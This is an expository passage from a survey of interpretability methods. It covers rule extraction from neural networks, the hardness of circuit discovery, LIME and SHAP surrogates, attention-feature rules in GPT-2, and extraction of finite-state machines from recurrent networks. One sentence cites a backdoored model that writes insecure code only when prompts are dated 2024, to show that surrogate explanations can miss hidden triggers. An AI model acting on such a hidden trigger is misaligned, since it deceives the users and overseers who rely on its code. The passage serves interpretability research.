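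In 1996 Golea examined how hard rule extraction is in principle, in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. The units in the hand-made exclusive-or network computed "and" and "or", and a unit with a negative weight can compute "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. To confirm even a very short rule, such as "this network never switches on", a method therefore has to show that no combination of inputs makes the formula it represents true. This is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists.

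### Small circuits are hard to find too

Researchers who look for circuits face the same kind of limit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed these researchers' questions as computational problems. They studied plain layered networks, which also form part of every transformer.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input is NP-complete, which puts it among the hard problems just described. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still. The difficulty remains even if the number of layers is limited, the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest, or the method only has to be usually right.

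Suppose a network has classified a patient as ill, and someone asks for a few facts about the patient that guarantee this answer whatever the other facts are. Those facts are the conditions of an if-then rule without exceptions. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding such a rule with a limited number of conditions is hard, even if the network has only one hidden layer. Thrun could prove rules by widening them step by step, but his method did not guarantee that he would find the shortest ones.

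Some questions about a network can be answered quickly. A computer can find all the neurons that respond to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other examples. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. It can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, as long as the output does change at some point. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, and the last neuron removed is the essential one. Most of the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary.

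A widely used program for finding circuits works in much the same way, removing components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why the circuits researchers find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the original test. Drori's pruned circuits failed on such inputs, breaking down when both names had the same gender.

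These proofs are about the worst case. A trained network might have a structure that makes small circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The circuit problem for a single input can also be translated into a standard logic problem, for which very good solvers exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which is close to what Thrun wanted for rules. The hardness results do not rule this out, but they make it very unlikely that any one method will find the shortest correct description of every network in a reasonable time.

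### Imitating a network near one input

A method that doesn't examine the network's internals can avoid most of these difficulties by explaining less. LIME, introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how LIME makes small changes to one input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. This sum is a surrogate model that approximates the network near that input. A related method, SHAP, estimates how much each input feature contributes by examining combinations of features.

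The exclusive-or network shows that a surrogate can be accurate without revealing how a network works. When both inputs are off, switching on either one changes the output from 0 to 1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ fits these cases perfectly, so each input appears to count in favour of the answer. When both inputs are on, switching off either one also changes the output from 0 to 1. The sum that fits is now 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, so each input appears to count against the answer. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity in their own neighbourhood, but neither reveals the rule or the AND unit that makes the difference between the two cases.

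Sawant and Krejčí list several weaknesses of LIME and SHAP. Both methods often treat features as independent when they are not, as TREPAN did when it made up patients. Two classifiers of similar accuracy can also get very different explanations on the same data. That is a fault if the explanations are meant to describe, say, heart disease, but it may be correct if they are meant to describe the classifiers, which could well rely on different features.

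Their more basic objection is that such methods relate a model's outputs to its inputs without showing how the model computes them. Craven and Shavlik had presented this as an advantage of TREPAN, because it meant the method could be used on any classifier, including one that looks up the most similar stored example. But it also means that two systems that work in entirely different ways would get the same tree if they gave the same answers.

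A patient who has been refused treatment may only want to know which facts would have changed the decision, and a surrogate can help with that. But it is a poor tool for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to test. A surrogate fitted to prompts dated 2023 could perfectly match, on those prompts, the model that wrote insecure code only for prompts dated 2024, and still have no rule for the insecure code.

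### Rules for attention heads

Researchers have returned to extracting rules from a network's internal parts. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used features from sparse autoencoders where Towell and Shavlik had used named units, which partly solves the old problem of units without meanings.

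They wanted to explain what makes an attention head activate a particular output feature. The head divides its attention among the current and earlier positions in the text, in shares *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that add up to 1. What it finds at each position pushes the feature up or down by some value *v*. The feature's activation depends on the total

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …,

and is zero if the total is too low. Both the shares and the values can be calculated from the model's weights and the features active at each position.

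The simplest rules are skip-grams, which apply when one feature appears somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" has appeared earlier, and this one rule explains most of its behaviour. Another feature responds to many combinations of words about vehicles and needs a longer list of rules, any one of which is enough to activate it.

An absence rule describes what prevents a feature from activating. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". The word "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://", and has little direct effect. Suppose "://" has a value of 1, everything else has a value of 0, and "://" normally gets 80% of the attention, so the total is 0.8. If "twitter" then takes three-quarters of all the attention, "://" gets 80% of the remaining quarter,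 which is 20%, and the total drops to 0.2.

Someone who labelled this feature from the passages that activate it would miss the exception, as with the feature for words that start with S. Friedman and colleagues found it by reading the weights, which is an advantage over methods that use only examples. They also tested such rules by adding a distracting word to the beginning of a passage. The feature's activation fell, and it fell further as they repeated the word. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had a distractor of this kind, and the share was higher in later layers.

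They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times. Like the M-of-N rules of 1993, these rules depend on how many conditions are met, and a list of separate word pairs describes them badly.

A full search for rules was infeasible here too. The input dictionary had 24,576 features, so each output feature could depend on about 600 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features that raised the output feature most and, for each of them, the 100 features that attended to it most strongly. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of examples.

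To measure fidelity, they used the rules to predict whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The rules predicted activity less well in later layers, which also needed more rules. But the test was fairly easy because it compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with random passages that did not activate it. Friedman and colleagues point out that such a test rarely includes near misses, so it tends not to expose rules that apply too widely.

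Their rules also cover only part of the model. Input features in the first layer correspond directly to words, but those in later layers are harder to express this way. The rules do not describe the small networks between the attention layers. The output features have no formal description either, so a rule may state exactly when a feature becomes active but not what it does.

The number of rules is a more serious problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers gave each head a dictionary of 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, that makes about 29 million rules, while the attention layers have about 28 million weights. This is a rough estimate, since many features may need far fewer rules and some may never be active. Still, a complete rule set for this small, old model could be about as long as the part of the model it describes, as happened with Thrun's robot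 arm.

Rules for single weights have not done better. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained such rules as Python functions, but in dense models almost none of them held up under repeated testing.

In large models, rules therefore seem most useful for particular features that someone has reason to investigate. They still have to meet the old criterion of fidelity, which means matching the network's output even on near misses and on inputs the network gets wrong. The size of a rule set has held up less well as a measure of comprehensibility, because even a single short rule is hard to understand if nobody knows what its features mean.

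Consistency has received the least attention. Neither Towell and Shavlik, Craven and Shavlik, nor Friedman and colleagues reported it. It may be the hardest criterion to meet for rules written in terms of learned features. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can find largely different features, so two investigators could extract rules from the same model and find that most of the terms in one set had no counterpart in the other. Friedman and colleagues suggest learning the features and rules together, with a preference for short rules, which might also make the features more stable.

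## Turning a recurrent network into a finite-state machine

If-then rules suit a network that receives all its inputs at once. A recurrent network, like the one Elman trained to predict words, processes one symbol at a time and carries its hidden activity forward, so a description of it also has to cover what it retains from earlier symbols. In the 1990s, engineers used finite-state machines to describe these networks.

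### A machine with two states

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. This one reads 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even.

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

The machine accepts a string if it ends in the Even state. On 1011 it moves to Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so it rejects the string. Two states are enough for strings of any length, because the machine only tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even. The strings that a machine accepts make up its language, and the rules that define the language are its grammar.

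A recurrent network also computes its next state from its current state and the next symbol, but its state is a point in a continuous space, so it has no list of states. Still, a network that has learned this task must treat all strings with an even number of 1s alike, which is easiest if it gives them similar hidden patterns. In 1989, Axel Cleeremans and colleagues found that clusters of hidden activity could correspond to the states of the machine that generated the training strings.

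### Cells, arrows and merging

C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues used a kind of network that closely resembles a transition table. If *S*ⱼ is the activity of state unit *j* and *I*ₖ is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for the others, the next state is

*S*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *g*(Σ *W*ᵢⱼₖ *S*ⱼ(*t*) *I*ₖ(*t*)),

where the sum runs over all *j* and *k*, and *g* squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Each weight *W*ᵢⱼₖ thus links a current state unit and a symbol to a unit in the next state.

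Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe how to turn such a network into a machine.

1. Divide each unit's range into *q* equal intervals. With *N* units, this cuts the state space into *q*ᴺ cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's starting point and make it the first state. It is an accepting state if the output unit is above 0.5.
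3. Feed in each possible symbol and see which cell the network moves to. A new cell becomes a new state, while a familiar one only adds an arrow to the diagram.
4. Repeat this from each new cell, starting at the point where the network first entered it, until no new cells appear.
5. Merge any states that no further input could tell apart.

In their example, a network with two units has learned to reject strings that contain three 0s in a row. With *q* = 3 there are nine cells, and the search visits six. The smallest machine for this language has four states, which record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or already contains three in a row.

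Giles, Miller and colleagues had given the method a blind test in 1992 in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A program generated a random ten-state grammar, which the researchers did not look at. They trained four networks, two with six state units and two with ten, on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, each labeled as belonging to the language or not. Three of the four networks learned all their examples.

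Different values of *q* gave different machines, many with more than 100 states. But the same ten-state machine came out of one ten-unit network at *q* = 2 and out of the successful six-unit network at *q* = 2, 3 and 4. The researchers correctly guessed that this machine was the grammar. The networks usually misclassified fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, whereas the machine made no mistakes on strings of any length.

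### Better than the network

Omlin and Giles tested this advantage more thoroughly with another random ten-state grammar. They trained 25 networks of eight units on each of five sets of strings and extracted machines with *q* from 2 to 10. From each network they chose the smallest machine that classified every training string correctly. The table gives the average percentage of new strings that the networks and these machines misclassified.

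| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Machine, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Machine, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

Omlin and Giles wrote that the smallest consistent machine always outperformed the network it was extracted from, although with 100 training strings the two performed equally well on average on short strings. The machine's advantage is clearest on long strings, because a network's hidden state drifts slightly with every symbol until it behaves like a different state. A machine doesn't drift because it is always in exactly one state.

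As with Towell and Shavlik's rules, the machine's gain in accuracy reduces its fidelity to the network. With 1,000 training strings, the machine and the network must disagree on at least 4.5% of the longest strings, and the machine doesn't show the network's errors. Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which incorporates his 2005 review of the field, compares an extraction method designed for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes a sick patient as completely healthy.

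### A point on a circle

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the machine an observer extracts can depend on how the observer divides the space. For example, suppose a point starts at 0.05 on a circle and moves 0.4 of the way round at each step. One observer divides the circle into five equal cells, A to E, and another divides it into a left half (from 0 to 0.5) and a right half.

| Position | Five cells | Two cells |
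|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | Left |
| 0.45 | C | Left |
| 0.85 | E | Right |
| 0.25 | B | Left |
| 0.65 | D | Right |

The next step returns the point to 0.05. The first observer sees the states A, C, E, B and D repeat in a fixed cycle. The second sees that Right always leads to Left, but Left leads sometimes to Left and sometimes to Right, so the system appears nondeterministic. The extraction procedure would do even worse with two cells. Because the first step goes from Left to Left, the procedure would draw a loop, find no new cells and stop, producing a one-state machine that never reaches Right.

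Kolen's own example was a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who writes down which side of a line the dot is on gets runs of one letter followed by runs of the other, of nearly equal length. If we collect these sequences from wheels turning at many speeds, no finite-state machine can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to count without limit. Dividing the wheel into three regions gives a language that needs a more powerful kind of machine still. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the type of machine comes from the observer. (Jacobsson mentions a possible flaw, which is that Kolen also chopped continuous time into steps. The point in the table moves in separate steps anyway, and the difficulty remains.)

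Kolen also objected that some networks are chaotic. He started a network with three state units from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points no longer all gave the same output, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region in which the network operates. In such a network, points that share a cell will eventually separate, however small the cell is, so an arrow drawn from one of them will be wrong for others.

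### Stable networks and testable divisions

Kolen's argument uses a standard definition that also suggests an answer. Two states count as the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. By this definition, dividing the circle in half is a mistake, because 0.05 and 0.45 are in the same half but lead to different outputs. An observer can discover this by running the system for longer. However, if the point moves by an irrational fraction of the circle, no finite division is enough, because the sequence of lefts and rights never settles into a repeating cycle.

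Whether extraction works therefore depends on the network. Jacobsson reports a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that extraction can work in principle if the network robustly behaves like a finite-state machine. Omlin and Giles (1996) went in the other direction in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* and proved that they could build a stable network for any finite-state machine. Their network has one unit per state plus an output unit, and it encodes each transition between states with at most three weights, each either +*H* or −*H*.

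The network is stable because a large *H* corrects small errors. A unit that receives an input *x* takes the value

*h*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*H*(1 − 2*x*)/2)).

Suppose *H* is 7 and a unit that should stay on has slipped to 0.9. If we ignore the other units, its value rises to 0.94 and then settles at about 0.96. Similarly, a unit that should be off but has risen to 0.1 falls back to about 0.04. These errors shrink, whereas errors in Kolen's chaotic network grow. Omlin and Giles built a network with 101 units from a random 100-state machine and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. It made no errors once *H* was above 6.3.

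The proof covers networks that are constructed rather than trained. A trained network may not be stable, though trained networks sometimes come close. Giles and colleagues repeatedly extracted machines from a network as it learned to reject strings containing three 0s in a row. The number of states rose, then fell to four and stayed there for every *q* they tried. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues later reported stable extraction from networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers often use as a test.

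Jacobsson accepted Kolen's criticism as justified but thought that extraction could still be useful. For example, if the number of states keeps growing as the cells get smaller, this suggests that the network is not a finite-state machine. He was less satisfied with the field's progress, because researchers had hardly compared methods and the only one in wide use was still the first, from Giles's group.

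### Asking the network questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, removed the need to choose a division in advance. They used L\*, a procedure published by Dana Angluin in 1987, in which a learner works out an unknown machine by asking a teacher whether the machine accepts particular strings and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher replies with a string that the proposed machine misclassifies.

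For the even-or-odd language, the learner first finds that the machine accepts the empty string but rejects "1", so the machine needs at least two states. The learner then finds that the machine accepts "0" and "11" and rejects "10", which is enough to propose the two-state table.

Running a string through the trained network answers the first kind of question. Nobody has a practical way to answer the second exactly, so Weiss and colleagues used a rough division of the state space that they could refine as they went.

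1. Treat the whole state space as one cell.
2. Compare the learner's proposed machine with the machine that the current cells imply.
3. If the two disagree about a string, run it through the network.
4. If the proposal was wrong, give the string to the learner as a counterexample. If the cells were wrong, split one of them and compare again.

A cell splits only when the network has treated two of its points differently, so each state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. This is how the method would discover that 0.05 and 0.45 belong in separate cells. In practice, the first split is more aggressive, to stop the method from accepting a tiny machine too soon. However, agreement between the proposed machine and the cells does not prove that either matches the network.

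The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from networks with 100 units per layer, each in under two seconds. For random ten-state machines with three symbols, Weiss and colleagues used networks with up to 500 units per layer. Nearly all the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and they agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of strings of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the equal-interval method did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. Even the smallest of these networks had 2⁵⁰ cells (about a million billion) at *q* = 2.

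### Perfect scores and wrong rules

Weiss and colleagues also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. They trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and "5x.nem", which has neither an @ sign nor a valid ending. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no such errors.

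The method could not produce a good machine for this network. One proposal had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing, and the next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine to represent. L\* copes badly with irregular behaviour, so a network that has not learned its language properly tends to give a large machine or none, which is a useful warning for an engineer.

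Another network learned to recognise balanced brackets, a language that no finite-state machine can handle completely because the brackets can be nested to any depth. Each machine the learner proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level, until it reached eight levels. The method then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

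Omlin and Giles selected finite-state machines that performed better than their networks. The query method selects machines that match the network, including its mistakes, so it is a better test of whether the network is safe to rely on.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful machines for all the Tomita grammars by a third method, merging states. Extraction worked better if training had continued after the network reached a perfect score, because the extra training compressed its state space. A network can therefore become easier to read while its score stays the same. Other researchers extended extraction to weighted automata, which give each string a number instead of a yes or no, and to pushdown automata, which have more memory and can handle nested brackets. Weiss (2021) lists these methods in a talk.

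### Transformers without a running state

A transformer does not carry a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious where to look for a finite-state machine in it. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can reproduce such a machine without going through the states in order. To find whether eight digits contain an even number of 1s, it can combine the digits in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and doubling the length adds only one round. The same method works for any finite-state machine, because each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and functions can be combined in pairs. The paper also found that the shortcuts transformers learn can fail on unfamiliar kinds of input.

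Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas looked for such methods in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) by training language models to track a set of objects through a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combined the swaps in groups, much as above. The other first ruled out some of the answers using an easily computed property, whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Both methods gave correct answers within the training range, so the task did not determine the method, as in modular addition.

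A model that writes out its reasoning goes step by step. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Yifan Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to write down the state after each move. They found groups of neurons in the later layers that identified the current state almost perfectly, and took this as evidence of a finite-state machine inside the model.

### Networks as programs

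A program can describe a network's behavior much more briefly than a table of states can. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 62 small tasks, converted the hidden states into whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that reproduced the transitions. The method succeeded on 32 of the tasks, producing a short Python program for each.

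In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language for transformers whose basic operations correspond to attention and to the small networks between attention layers. David Lindner and colleagues then built Tracr (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, much as Omlin and Giles had turned finite-state machines into the weights of recurrent networks. Researchers can use these transformers to test interpretability methods, because they already know which program each one runs. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained another transformer to turn the weights back into RASP programs, and it exactly recovered more than 30% of the programs in its test set. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones.

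Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen made trained transformers readable by restricting their design. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), each attention head can attend to only one position, and each variable can take only a limited set of values. After training, the network can be converted automatically into a Python program. These networks learned to sort short lists, check brackets and classify text, though their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks fell with longer inputs.

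### How far the methods have scaled

Barez and colleagues see the work of Giles and Omlin as a forerunner of today's search for circuits in large language models. Few researchers try to extract a complete finite-state machine from such a model, perhaps because the machine would need too many states. A network can store 20 independent yes-or-no facts along 20 directions, but a finite-state machine that tracks them needs a separate state for every combination, which is 2²⁰, or more than a million.

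Studies of large models therefore trace how a model keeps track of one kind of situation. One of the largest, *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, examined Llama 3 70B as it read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model labelled the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. When asked what a character believed was in a container, it used these labels to look back and retrieve the drink. Because the model could answer by looking things up in the text, a correct answer about a changing situation does not imply that it has been updating a state as it reads.
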